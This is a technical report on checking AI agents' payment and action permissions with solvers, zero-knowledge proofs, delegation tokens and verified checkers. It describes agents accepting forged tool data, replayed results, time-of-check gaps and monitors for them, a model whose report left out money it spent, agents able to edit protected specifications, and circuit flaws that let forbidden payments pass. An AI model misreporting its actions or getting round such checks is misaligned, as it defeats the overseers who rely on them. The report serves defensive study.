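| System | States | Explicit: listing steps | Explicit: proving / verifying | Symbolic: proving / verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection protocol | 390 | 14 s | 2 s / 0.2 s | 1 min / 10 s |
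| Network address request | 3,600 | 31 min | 1 min / 38 s | 25 min / 3 min |
| Same, with longer waits | 2 million | Too many states | Not run | 25 min / 3 min |
| Scheduler, four processes | 320 | 1 min | 0.7 s / 0.3 s | 68 min / 8 min |
| Scheduler, five processes | 1,200 | 33 min | 12 s / 3 s | Out of memory |

The explicit-state proof is tiny, but the verifier has to list the steps too, so the total time for the address request is closer to half an hour than to 38 seconds. The time also grows with the square of the number of states. If single payments can reach 1,500 euros, a faulty workflow could bring the day's total to anywhere from 0 to 3,000 euros. That gives 3,001 possible values in whole euros, which is close to the most the explicit-state scheme managed, and 300,001 in cents. The symbolic scheme's work depends on the number of conditions to refute, which is why longer waits made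 no difference to it but it could not handle a fifth process.

### How close these methods are to agent policies

None of these four teams tested its method on an agent's permissions. Their benchmarks were device drivers and other programs, competition problems, network protocols and a scheduler. The sizes they reached are still encouraging, because the payment rule needs only a handful of steps and the gate built by Yu and colleagues uses only ten rules for an airline. Refutations for policies like these should take seconds or minutes to prove, which is acceptable because the company does this once per version. The proving time is harder to predict for a handbook that translates into more than a thousand rules, because its refutations might be short or enormous.

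The missing theories are a bigger obstacle. Luick and colleagues leave arrays, quantifiers and bit-vectors (numbers with a fixed count of bits) to future work. Bit-vectors would be the natural way to model Cedar's arithmetic, which fails when a sum grows too large. The company could translate the numbers into bits and use ZKUNSAT, but the refutation would be longer. ZKSMT also lacks a theory of strings, so it can't express "the address ends in the company's domain", though it can express "the supplier is Acme" as an equality.

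Some ordinary features of a policy can also add an unexpected amount of work to the proof. If the formula spells out a list of 1,000 suppliers as one clause, the width is at least 1,000, and ZKUNSAT does extra work for that width at every step, even if the refutation never uses the list. Writing "s is listed" as an uninterpreted function avoids this here, because the daily limit holds whatever is on the list, so the proof doesn't need its contents.

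Another plausible use is comparing two secret versions of a policy. After an update, the company could prove to the bank that New ∧ ¬Old has no solution, meaning that the new version permits nothing the old one forbade. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) already uses ZKUNSAT's protocol for a similar task, showing that two circuits compute the same function.

Hiding the policy itself takes more work. Luo and colleagues ran their tests on public formulas. They state that the protocol also works on secret formulas, but that proving a secret formula correctly describes a secret program is a separate problem. This is easier for a policy, which is already a formula. The bank still has to see the part that expresses its own question, t + a > 1500, or the company could refute an unrelated formula.

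### What the bank learns about a policy it cannot read

If the protocol succeeds, the bank knows that the committed policy permits no payment that takes the total above 1,500 euros. It learns almost nothing else, and a very bad policy can still satisfy a single property. For example, the payment rule without its brackets has no working daily limit, but the company could still prove that it permits no payment above 500 euros without a manager's approval.

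Hidden assumptions can make a proof misleading. If the committed formula contained the assumption that managers never approve anything, the faulty rule would pass the daily-limit query as well. The bank therefore needs to see every assumption, or have evidence that the gate evaluates exactly the committed formula. It also needs a public definition of t, including whether the total counts payments in progress.

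The bank could ask for more properties, but each answer reveals more of the policy. If the company can prove that the total never exceeds 1,500 euros but not that it never exceeds 1,499, the bank can infer the exact limit. A complete list of properties would determine the decision on every request, so the bank would know everything the policy does without reading it. Berrang and colleagues warn that a public property or certificate may determine the secret system in the same way, and leave the problem open. Their certificate for the connection protocol reveals that the system makes at most three attempts.

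The bank must also check that the company uses the same commitment here as in its proofs about individual payments. Otherwise the company could prove the daily limit for one policy and let the agent pay under another, and every proof would still be valid.

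## Tying the proof to the agent, the request and what is executed

Anyone who sees a proof can copy it. Suppose the bank receives a proof that a payment obeys the payment rule, but nothing ties the proof to that payment. The bank's verification would still succeed if another agent presented the proof as its own. It would also succeed if the purchasing agent attached the proof to a larger payment, reused it after the company had tightened the rule, or sent it again the next day.

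### Four conditions and a freshness check

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández prevent this by putting the details into the public statement x, so that a proof made for one set of details fails for another. Their statement and witness are

x = (id, Q, C, pid, n, τ)

w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

Here q is the request and c is its context, meaning circumstances such as the day's total. Q and C are hashes of the two. The identifier id belongs to the agent, pid identifies the policy and its version, n is a nonce and τ is a time. The witness also contains the agent's secret key sk, a random number ρ and private attributes such as the agent's role. The relation holds if four conditions are true:

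1. Commit(sk, ρ) = id, so the prover knows the secret behind the identifier.
2. H(q) = Q, so the request in the witness is the one in the statement.
3. H(c) = C, which does the same for the context.
4. P(attrs, q, c) = 1, so the policy P that pid identifies permits the request.

The gate accepts a request only if the proof is valid, the gate has never accepted n before, and τ lies within a time window that the gate sets.

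| Misuse | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Another agent presents the proof under its own name | The identifier id (condition 1) |
| Someone attaches the proof to a different payment | The request hash Q (condition 2) |
| The agent presents a proof made for a different day's total | The context hash C (condition 3) |
| The agent uses a proof made under an old policy | The policy identifier pid, together with condition 4 |
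| Someone sends the same proof twice | The nonce n and the gate's list of used nonces |
| Someone holds a proof back and sends it much later | The time τ and the gate's time window |

The hashes match only if both sides write a request in exactly the same form. Otherwise "500" and "500.00" would produce different values of Q for the same payment. The nonce and the time must also be in the statement, or an attacker could send an old proof with a new nonce.

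The gate needs a clock that the agent can't set. In tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an agent accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs, but did not accept a forged date in a note. A gate that took the time from the agent could therefore accept an expired proof.

Attackers can replay tool results as well as proofs. For example, an attacker might answer a new query about a supplier with last month's "account verified". *TRAP* (2026) tested three defences on email and file-sharing tasks: matching each result to the call that produced it, attaching a single-use ticket, and rejecting actions based on an outdated state. All three prevented wrong changes in the cases tested. Matching kept the old result from reaching the agent, while the other two let it through but blocked the action that followed.

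The four conditions don't establish where the private attributes come from, so whoever writes the policy has to make P check a signature on them. Otherwise, an agent could invent a manager's approval and prove that its payment complies. The conditions don't establish where the context comes from either, so the bank has to compare C with a value from someone it trusts to report the ledger.

The hashes Q and C may also reveal what they are meant to hide because, unlike id, they contain no random number. If the context is just the day's total in whole euros, the bank can hash every possible value from 0 to 1,500 and see which one matches. The proof would still be zero-knowledge, because the leak is in the statement being proved. Adding a random number to the data before hashing would fix this.

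### What the prototype covers

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a smaller version with the proof system Groth16. Its statement contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the agent's plan, a nonce and a time. On a desktop computer, averaged over 20 runs, it gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuit size | 531 constraints |
| Preparing the witness | 62 ms |
| Producing the proof | 352 ms |
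| Verifying the proof | 309 ms |
| Proof size | 805 bytes |

The times include starting a new program for each operation, which probably accounts for most of the verification time. PTV, a draft standard that also uses Groth16, gives a verification time of less than 5 milliseconds, according to *AAC Construction Specification* (Hasbini, 2026), a self-published design for private delegation.

The prototype binds the proof to the agent and its plan, keeps the attributes private and leaves replay protection to the gate. Policy binding is only partial, because the rules are built into the circuit and the statement has no policy identifier. There is no context binding, so a proof made when the company had spent 200 euros could still verify after it had spent 1,400, provided the nonce was unused and the time window was open.

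The paper lists the plan's SHA-256 hash among the conditions that the circuit proves, but the prototype's circuit has only 531 constraints, and computing SHA-256 in this kind of circuit normally takes more than 20,000. The prototype therefore probably computes the hash outside the circuit and passes in the result. If so, the proof alone would not show that the hash was computed from the plan the policy approved.

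Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández only sketch their security arguments and leave the full reductions to future work. For request binding, they argue that an attacker who moves a proof to another request must either break the soundness of Groth16 or find two requests with the same hash. Their argument for agent binding is similar. The definitions consider only an attacker who presents a copied proof unchanged. An attacker might instead try to convert it into a proof of another statement. Ordinary soundness doesn't rule this out if the other statement is true, so a full treatment would need a stronger property.

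### A permitted request and an executed one

Even a complete version of the relation would prove only that the policy permits the request. Suppose the agent proves that it may pay Acme 400 euros, the gate returns "permit", and the agent then calls the payment tool itself with a different account number. The proof is still valid, but for a payment that was never made. The prover computes the proof before the action, so the proof can't constrain what the agent does afterwards. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary authorisation, where an "allow" decision doesn't establish that execution depended on it.

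An approved request can also run after the conditions it was checked against have changed. For example, if a gate checks two payments before either reaches the ledger, neither check accounts for the other payment. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem and studied it in file systems long before AI agents existed.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of it in agents based on language models. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and judged by hand that 56 had a possible gap. In these tasks, one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

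- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14 per cent in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to think in between.

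With all three combined, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. On 66 tasks, that is about three fewer vulnerable runs, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The 12 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The shorter gap is the clearest benefit, but another agent's payment can still arrive in the 0.07 seconds that remain.

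By July 2026, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) had found only one other paper on the problem. That paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), studies agents that operate a web browser, where a page can change after the agent has chosen what to click.

### Putting the check inside the write

A later defence removes the gap by making the check part of the change. For the daily limit, the gate could send its database this command:

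```
UPDATE ledger SET spent = spent + 400
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE AND spent + 400 <= 1500
```

The database checks the limit and reserves the money in a single operation, so no other payment can be processed between the check and the reservation. If the payment would now exceed the limit, the database changes nothing and the gate refuses the payment.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such conditions on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They deliberately changed the data between check and use. A separate check beforehand was useless here. It led to unsafe writes in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as no check at all. The alternatives all prevented unsafe writes under the conditions they were built for, but some also blocked many harmless actions:

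| Check inside the write | Share of harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has the record that the agent read changed? | 80% |
| Do the safety conditions still hold? | 0% |

Checking the safety conditions works best, but only if someone has listed them all. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five. A condition that depends on another service is also harder to enforce, because the database can't stop that service from changing its data.

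How well the check for a changed record works depends on what supplies the version number of the record the agent read. When the language model supplied it, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe write. The worst of the three models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one in its input in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. Sometimes that number matched the record's new version, so an outdated action passed the check. When the surrounding software kept the number, no unsafe writes occurred. These were small models, but there is no reason to rely on a larger one for a number that the gate can store itself.

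The context hash C in the relation has the same weakness as the check for a changed record. A gate could accept a proof only if C matches the ledger at the moment of the write. This would be safe, but any other payment made in the meantime, even one of 10 euros, would invalidate the proof. If each proof takes 14 to 28 seconds, as in the tests of Prezta, a busy company might rarely finish one before another payment changes the ledger. The agent could instead prove that a payment of 400 euros is allowed for any total up to 1,100 euros, and the gate could check inside the write that the total is at most 1,100 euros.

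### Who executes the request, and who can show it

The simplest remedy is to have the program that checks the request also execute it, as the Airlock does. *APEX* (2026) proves that every effect of an agent's work is authorised if the gate controls every external effect before it happens and the gate's rules permit only what the user's task authorises. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate on a separate machine that keeps the passwords and keys, so the agent has no credentials for calling a tool directly.

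For the purchasing agent, the bank can do this job. It verifies the proof, reads the supplier and amount from the same message, and pays that supplier exactly that amount. It doesn't have to trust the company's gate to execute the right payment.

This doesn't help an outsider who executes nothing, such as an auditor who wants to know whether an agent deleted only the files it was allowed to delete. Trusted hardware can give the auditor evidence about the operator's gate. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running. The auditor checks the attestation against the gate's published code. If that code checks and executes each request in one step, the auditor has good evidence that the requests executed were the ones checked.

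The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker, and the attestation covers the code but not whether its inputs are true. Attestation is also harder with several agents. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), current systems mainly let one party check one environment, and nobody has fully worked out how to combine such checks along a chain of agents and tools.

Signed receipts take fewer resources to produce, but they provide evidence only after the action. The receipts in *CATP* (2026) link a decision to hashes of the request and of the policy then in force. The software copies these hashes from the record it made at the time of the decision, so a later change to the policy can't alter what the receipt shows. But *CATP* acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the machine issuing it was honest or performed the steps in the stated order. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management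 (AARM)* (2026) also requires receipts to include the result of the action, which lets an auditor compare what the gate permitted with what reportedly happened.

The reliability of a receipt depends on who signs it. In the OpenAI incident of June 2026, the model's final report left out the money it had spent, and a receipt signed by that model would have been no more reliable. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the receiving service sign the receipt instead. If the bank signs a receipt for a payment of 400 euros to Acme, an auditor can compare it with the request in the proof. This reveals a substituted payment, but only after the money has been sent.

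### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a travel agent to book trains and limits it to 200 euros per payment. The travel agent then submits a payment of 450 with a valid proof that the company's payment rule permits it. The proof is correct, but the travel agent has exceeded the authority it received. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández add a condition for each agent k in such a chain:

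scopeₖ ⊆ scopeₖ₋₁

Each agent's scope, the set of actions it may take, must lie within the scope of the agent before it. The paper states this condition informally and leaves its formal treatment to later work.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) implements the idea with signed tokens. The company signs the first block of a token, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the authority on. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the next agent's name, a scope no wider than its own and a reason. The tool's server checks the signatures and the rules in all the blocks, and rejects a token if any block widens the scope. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that this type of token lets an agent narrow its permissions without contacting a central server.

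The tokens add very little delay. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying a token took 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2.75 seconds. Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules that AIP introduces, which limit the number of delegations and require a reason for each one. Nobody had used AIP in production when the paper appeared.

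A token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires. Its budget limits what can be spent with that token, but doesn't track total spending across tokens. A purchasing agent with a budget of 1,500 euros could give two other agents budgets of 1,000 euros each. Each agent's scope would be within the purchasing agent's, but together they could spend 2,000 euros. The company would still need a gate with a shared ledger.

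Recursive proofs could establish the same narrowing without showing the permissions to every server. Each agent would prove that the previous proof is valid and that its own scope lies within the previous agent's. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built BAID, which chains proofs recursively using the zkVM RISC Zero, but these proofs show that the registered program ran and that its steps followed one another in order. A separate signed credential sets out the agent's permissions.

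| | Token chain (AIP) | Recursive proofs (BAID) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chain shows | Who passed which permissions to whom | Which program ran, and the order of its steps |
| Narrowing of scope | The server checks it at every link | Outside the proof |
| Time to add a link | About 0.5 milliseconds | 38 to 40 seconds per turn of a conversation |
| Time to verify | Under 1 millisecond after five delegations | 43 milliseconds after one turn, 93 after three |
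| Size | About 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes after five delegations | 737 kilobytes after one turn, 1,236 after three |

BAID's proof grows by about 250 kilobytes per turn, roughly the size of one ordinary RISC Zero proof. The prototype therefore seems to attach each earlier proof instead of compressing the chain into one short proof. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which combines proofs about an agent's model and tools, mentions recursion as a way to hide a complete run but doesn't develop the idea.

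Hasbini describes a circuit that would check that each delegation narrows the agent's permissions, without revealing those permissions. It would compare each agent's scope with both its immediate parent's scope and the user's original grant. Otherwise, a compromised agent in the middle of the chain could claim more authority than it had received and delegate part of what it claimed. Hasbini gives figures of 0.81 seconds and 142 kilobytes for a proof but calls them illustrative. Until someone measures such a circuit, token chains are the better choice for operators who don't need to hide the permissions.

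An operator that needs proofs also has to decide where to verify them. Gopalakrishna compares checking a proof at every handover with checking one combined proof when the work leaves the organisation. Checking at every handover adds a delay each time but leaves a detailed record. The combined proof is verified only once but gives an auditor less detail about each step.

Both tokens and proofs need scopes that a program can compare. Limits on amounts and lists of suppliers are easy to compare, and a solver can do it with the query used earlier to compare two versions of a policy. Instructions such as "summarise these documents" are much harder. Surapani and colleagues report that several early proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but it remains unsettled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines while keeping the description understandable to users.

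## Checking the solver, the compiler and the circuit

A proof tied to the right agent and payment is still unreliable if the software behind it is wrong. When the bank accepts a proof that a payment obeys the payment rule, it relies on several programs, whose errors show up in different ways.

| Component | Possible error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compiler | The circuit enforces a different rule from the one the company approved | The gate and the circuit decide some request differently |
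| Solver | It answers "unsatisfiable" although a violation exists | Not at all, unless someone checks a refutation |
| Circuit or zkVM, too strict | An honest prover cannot prove that a permitted payment complies | The prover fails at once |
| Circuit or zkVM, too loose | A dishonest prover can "prove" that a forbidden payment complies | Not in normal use |
| Verifier | It accepts an invalid proof, or skips a comparison with the public data | Only when someone submits a bad proof |
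| Keys and parameters | The verifier uses the key for an old policy, or someone kept the secret from the setup | The key differs from the approved one; a kept secret leaves no trace |

The program that computes the proof is not in the table. An error in it can make the proof invalid or leak the witness, but it cannot make a false statement pass a correct circuit and verifier.

### How a missing constraint lets a payment through

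The payment rule's circuit needs a separate check that a − 1 fits in 16 bits. Without it, a payment of −100 euros would pass. If the agent has already spent 1,000 euros, for example, 500 − a and 1500 − (t + a) both equal 600, which fits in 16 bits.

The circuit can have this gap even after the company adds a ≥ 1 to its policy. In an ordinary program, a developer can rule out negative amounts by declaring the amount as an unsigned integer. A circuit has only field elements, so the compiler or the developer must turn that declaration into equations.

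Leaving out the equations bᵢ × (bᵢ − 1) = 0, which force each bit to be 0 or 1, would do more damage. For an unapproved payment of 600 euros, 500 − a is −100, or p − 100 in the finite field. A dishonest prover could set b₀ to p − 100 and all the other "bits" to 0. Their weighted sum would then equal 500 − a, so the payment would pass the range check, as would any other amount.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the missing bit equations, because the company's own software always supplies real bits. An attacker can write different software.

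### Bugs in real circuits and zkVMs

*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) cites two flaws in zero-knowledge systems. One, in the private-payment cryptocurrency Zcash, went unnoticed for years and could have let someone counterfeit coins in its largest private pool. The other was exploited in an attack on the service Aztec Connect that drained about $2.1 million.

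Kolozyan and colleagues then tested six automatic tools on 70 real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a widely used circuit language. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, at least one tool found 32 of the bugs (45.7 per cent). The complete projects compiled for 56 of the bugs, and on these the tools found only 11 (19.6 per cent), partly because they crashed or ran out of time. These figures measure how well the tools find bugs, not how common such bugs are. The researchers did not count false alarms.

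The tools found every case in isolated code where a program calculated a value that no equation constrained, but they missed every error in a circuit's overall design. Most of the tools look for *nondeterminism*, where the equations allow two different outputs for the same input. The missing bit equations cause nondeterminism because one number then has many "bit" representations. With the check on a − 1 missing, the circuit can instead give the same wrong answer every time, as it does for t = 1,000 and a = −100. To find that error, a tool needs a specification of what the circuit should do.

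With a zkVM, the operator doesn't write a circuit, but every program then depends on the zkVM's constraints. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs by running generated programs with known outputs and injecting faults, and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug was in RISC Zero, which Prezta and BAID both use. Auditors had already examined RISC Zero, but the bug still earned a $50,000 bounty.

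Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, found eleven more bugs in five zkVMs, including SP1. Some would let an attacker forge proofs or divert a program from its proper sequence of instructions. The developers have confirmed six and fixed three.

The paper's tool, ZEBRA, relies on the fact that a fixed program with a fixed input should have exactly one valid execution record. The constraints are too strict if no record satisfies them and too loose if several do. To check the addition 3 + 1, ZEBRA first allows any result from 0 to p − 1, then uses the constraints to narrow the range. Correct constraints leave only 4, but the faulty constraints in the paper's example also allow 7. If narrowing is not enough, ZEBRA splits the ranges and examines each part.

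ZEBRA can certify that a limited range of inputs contains no violation, which a fuzzer cannot do. Takahashi and colleagues leave extending this to all inputs for future work, and they do not consider errors in the compiler, the prover or the verifier.

### Proving that a circuit matches its specification

A formal proof can cover every input. Coglio, McCarthy and Smith (2023), in *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits*, used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that circuits match their specifications. One of their small examples compares two values u and v, such as a requested supplier and an entry on the list. The output w should be 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The circuit uses a helper value s, which the prover chooses:

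(u − v) × s = 1 − w and (u − v) × w = 0

If u = v, the left equation forces w = 1. If they differ, the right equation forces w = 0, and the prover can satisfy the left one with s = 1/(u − v). So every solution of the equations gives the specified output (soundness), and every pair of inputs has a solution (completeness). Without the right equation, a dishonest prover could choose s = 0 and w = 1 for two different suppliers, and the circuit would treat them as the same.

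Coglio and colleagues verified parts of Zcash and of Semaphore, an Ethereum project, including elliptic curve arithmetic. They also took a complete circuit for the BLAKE2s hash function from snarkVM, the software of the Aleo blockchain, and proved it sound. That proof took several person-days to develop and takes several hours to run.

Proving small components once and reusing the results worked better. Coglio and colleagues covered most of snarkVM's components for true-or-false values, field elements and integers this way, and found two missing constraints. One component converted a number into bits without requiring the bits to encode a value below p, so 0 could also become the bits of p. Another allowed both the positive and the negative square root. Aleo's developers fixed both before the blockchain launched. The proofs apply to circuits they extracted from the software, so an extraction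 error could mean they verified a different circuit.

Later work has moved from single components to whole zkVMs, often in Lean. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) proves that the constraints in S-two, a proof system from StarkWare, are sound, meaning that if they hold, some valid run of the program agrees with the public data. The work uncovered missing range checks while StarkWare was still designing the system. The theorem assumes that the Lean model matches S-two's code and that the code connects the components correctly.

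*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) starts from production code instead. It covers parts of Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, and RISC Zero's code for checking that an entry belongs to a Merkle tree.

### Solvers for equations in a finite field

Writing such proofs takes expert labour, so other researchers want to automate the work with a solver. To test a circuit for nondeterminism, they give the solver two copies of it with the same inputs and ask whether the outputs can differ. If the query is unsatisfiable, the inputs determine the outputs.

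Ordinary SMT solvers perform poorly on equations modulo a large prime p. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (Isabel, Rodríguez-Carbonell and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that combines several methods and tries the fast ones first. One of them suits range checks. If 16 values are each 0 or 1, their sum weighted by successive powers of two is at most 65,535 and cannot wrap around p, so the solver can treat it as ordinary integer arithmetic. The slowest method, Gröbner bases, can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The solver needed it for no more than 2 per cent of the problems in the larger of two collections.

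That collection has 1,602 problems about whether compilers produce correct equations. The new solver settled 92.4 per cent of them within five minutes each, compared with 83.4 per cent for the established solver cvc5. On 719 problems from Circom's standard library, it settled 99 per cent, in 1.26 seconds on average. These problems concern pieces of circuits, so the success rate for a complete authorisation circuit could be much lower. Isabel and colleagues acknowledge that their solver gives no evidence for an "unsatisfiable" answer, so the user has to trust it and the programs it calls.

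*Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (Antonino and Jain, 2026) presents a tool for developers who use Noir, another circuit language. A developer adds a condition that should hold at some point in the program. NAVe translates the compiler's intermediate output into a formula, and cvc5 searches for values that satisfy the constraints but break the condition. If it finds any, the developer gets them as a counterexample.

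The tests used 50 small programs from Noir's own repository, the largest with 984 instructions in the intermediate language. With one of cvc5's two methods for finite fields, NAVe finished checking every program within a minute, usually in under 20 seconds. The other method timed out on three programs, all with 32-bit range checks. Translating the programs into ordinary integer arithmetic led to 13 timeouts.

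Antonino and Jain chose programs that NAVe could handle. NAVe models only one of the intermediate language's 14 built-in functions, the range check. It could therefore check the payment rule's limits, but not the hashes for the supplier list or the signature on a manager's approval. It also doesn't check the later translation into the equations that the proof system uses.

### Certificates for a solver's answer

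A solver's wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to catch, because anyone can substitute the values it returns into the formula. A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to catch because it comes with no values to check. Torlak's guarantees for Cedar, for example, hold only if the solver is correct.

The remedy is a *certificate*, a refutation detailed enough for a small program to check. In the LRAT format for Boolean formulas, each line lists the earlier clauses that justify it, so the checker never has to search. ZKUNSAT needed two steps to refute the clauses ¬b ∨ m, b and ¬m, where b means "above 500 euros" and m means "approved". With these clauses numbered 1 to 3, LRAT needs only one line, which gives the empty clause with the hint "2, 3, 1". Clause 2 makes b true and clause 3 makes m false, which contradicts clause 1. Certificates for SMT solvers also have to justify arithmetic steps,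 for example by listing the multipliers for Farkas' lemma.

The checker can itself be wrong. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors in three existing checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a final line with no justification, and so "verified" that a satisfiable formula had no solution. Among the solvers, Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" to a question about a finite set of numbers. The Z3 errors concerned finite sets and, under unusual settings, integer division, so they would not affect the payment rule as written. Another solver, Sundance, ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, and so produced a valid refutation of the wrong problem. A checker must therefore also confirm that a certificate belongs to the original problem.

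### AI agents that build verified checkers

In Philipp's main project, published in November 2026, AI agents built checkers that don't share these errors. The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code.

For each certificate format, agents first wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, together with a simple checker and a proof that it accepts only correct refutations. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. After review, the agents that worked from the specifications could not edit them. Each finished program comes with a list of everything a user must still trust.

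Verus relies on Z3, which Philipp did not want to trust, so the agents extended Z3 to write certificates. They then ran the new checkers on every Z3 answer that Verus had used to verify those checkers. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, and a separate program with only one implementation certified the other 16. Certifying all the queries took about as long as Verus's own verification. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves and the rest were the project's own examples, so Philipp doesn't claim the same coverage for other software.

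He also planted defects to see whether the safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate in the test, but the tools that protected the process had six gaps. For example, an agent could change a protected specification with a shell command, and one altered program printed "verified" after rejecting a proof. The repaired tools stopped every planted defect, but the same list of defects had guided the repairs.

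Independent review mattered as much as the proofs. The agents' own tests all passed, but a reviewing agent found a query that passed every check even though its proof was spurious. The reviewers used the same family of models as the builders, so they may miss the same errors.

Users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read the input and print the verdict, and the part of Verus that translates Rust, which has three known errors. They also have to trust about 5,000 lines of specifications. The tools that protect those specifications run under the agents' user account, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

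### Which links have a machine-checked proof

| Link | What has a machine-checked proof | What remains trusted or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text to formal policy | Nothing | The whole translation |
| Formal policy to solver query | Five Cedar analyses | The solver's answer |
| Solver's answer | Checkers for Boolean certificates and some SMT certificates | Queries about strings and arrays |
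| Gate's evaluation of the policy | LeanGuard's evaluator | The facts it receives |
| Formal policy to circuit or zkVM program | No authorisation compiler described so far | Prezta's compiler has passed tests only |
| Circuit or zkVM constraints | S-two's constraints and many snarkVM components | The match between the model and the real code |
| Proof verifier | Parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero | The rest of the verifier |
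| Keys and parameters | Nothing | The setup and the record of approved keys |

None of these projects verifies the whole chain from policy text to verifier. Kolozyan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about zkVMs alone, finding isolated results that mostly concern the constraints.

The existing checkers and proofs also can't yet be combined. Philipp's SMT checkers accept only the kinds of query that Verus produces, so they could not certify the solver's answers in Cedar's analyses without an extension. The proofs about S-two don't cover RISC Zero, which Prezta runs on. To verify the chain for the payment rule, someone would have to prove that its compiler preserves the rule, that the zkVM runs the compiled program correctly, and that the bank's verifier accepts only valid proofs. The three theorems would also have to use the same definitions.

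## Combined systems and what their proofs cover

Several products and one draft standard attach a cryptographic proof to the policy check on an agent's action. These proofs often cover less than a buyer would assume. Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent has spent 1,000 euros today and wants to pay 400 more, this time to Acme, a listed supplier. Someone has to translate the payment rule, supply the facts, evaluate the rule, prove the result, verify the proof and make the payment.

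### PreFlight: a verdict now, a proof later

PreFlight is a guardrail service from ICME Labs. ICME says in its Product Hunt launch post that it built on ARc, AWS's method for translating English policies into SMT-LIB, and added zero-knowledge proofs. Drio's *icme-preflight MCP server*, a registry page that reproduces ICME's tool descriptions, shows how a request passes through the service.

The company submits the payment rule in English. PreFlight compiles it to SMT-LIB and returns an identifier, along with test scenarios for the company to review. The agent then describes its payment in words. PreFlight extracts values from the description, and a solver (Z3, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *mikeoss legal ai* (2026)) tests them against the rule. The result is "SAT" if the payment is allowed or "UNSAT" if it is blocked, and the agent's own software acts on it. The proof follows a few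 minutes later.

ICME claims that the check "cannot be jailbroken" because a solver makes the decision. That is true of the solver itself, but it receives only values extracted from the agent's description. ARc uses language models for this extraction, and PreFlight probably does too. ICME advises users to end the description with a claim such as "I assert this complies with the policy" to get the best extraction, so the agent's wording evidently affects the result. With a free screening tool, users are also told to skip the paid check if an action seems unrelated to the policy, so the wording can affect whether that check runs at all. If the agent describes a payment of 400 euros but sends 4,000 to the payment tool, the solver has checked the wrong payment.

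A missing value is dangerous here too, because PreFlight allows an action on "SAT" and the solver could fill in zero for the day's total. To prevent this, PreFlight would have to get the total from the ledger or refuse the request, but neither step appears in the tool descriptions.

The proofs come from Jolt Atlas, which Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) describe as a system for proving that a machine-learning model produced a given output. It accepts models in ONNX, an open format that represents a model as a fixed graph of operations on arrays of numbers. Some operations are inefficient to write as equations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For these, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier test large batches of such claims with little computation. The messages sent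 during that test would reveal the witness, so the prover sends commitments to them instead and mixes the real data with random data.

Z3 is not a graph of this kind. It is an ordinary program whose steps depend on the formula, and Jolt Atlas leaves out the registers and general memory that such a program uses. Proving a run of Z3 would take a zkVM, or a protocol such as ZKSMT that checks the solver's refutation. ICME's tool description promises a proof "that the check was performed correctly", which could refer to at least three other computations:

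- evaluating the compiled rule on the extracted values, which for the payment rule takes a few sums and comparisons
- running a separate model that predicts the verdict
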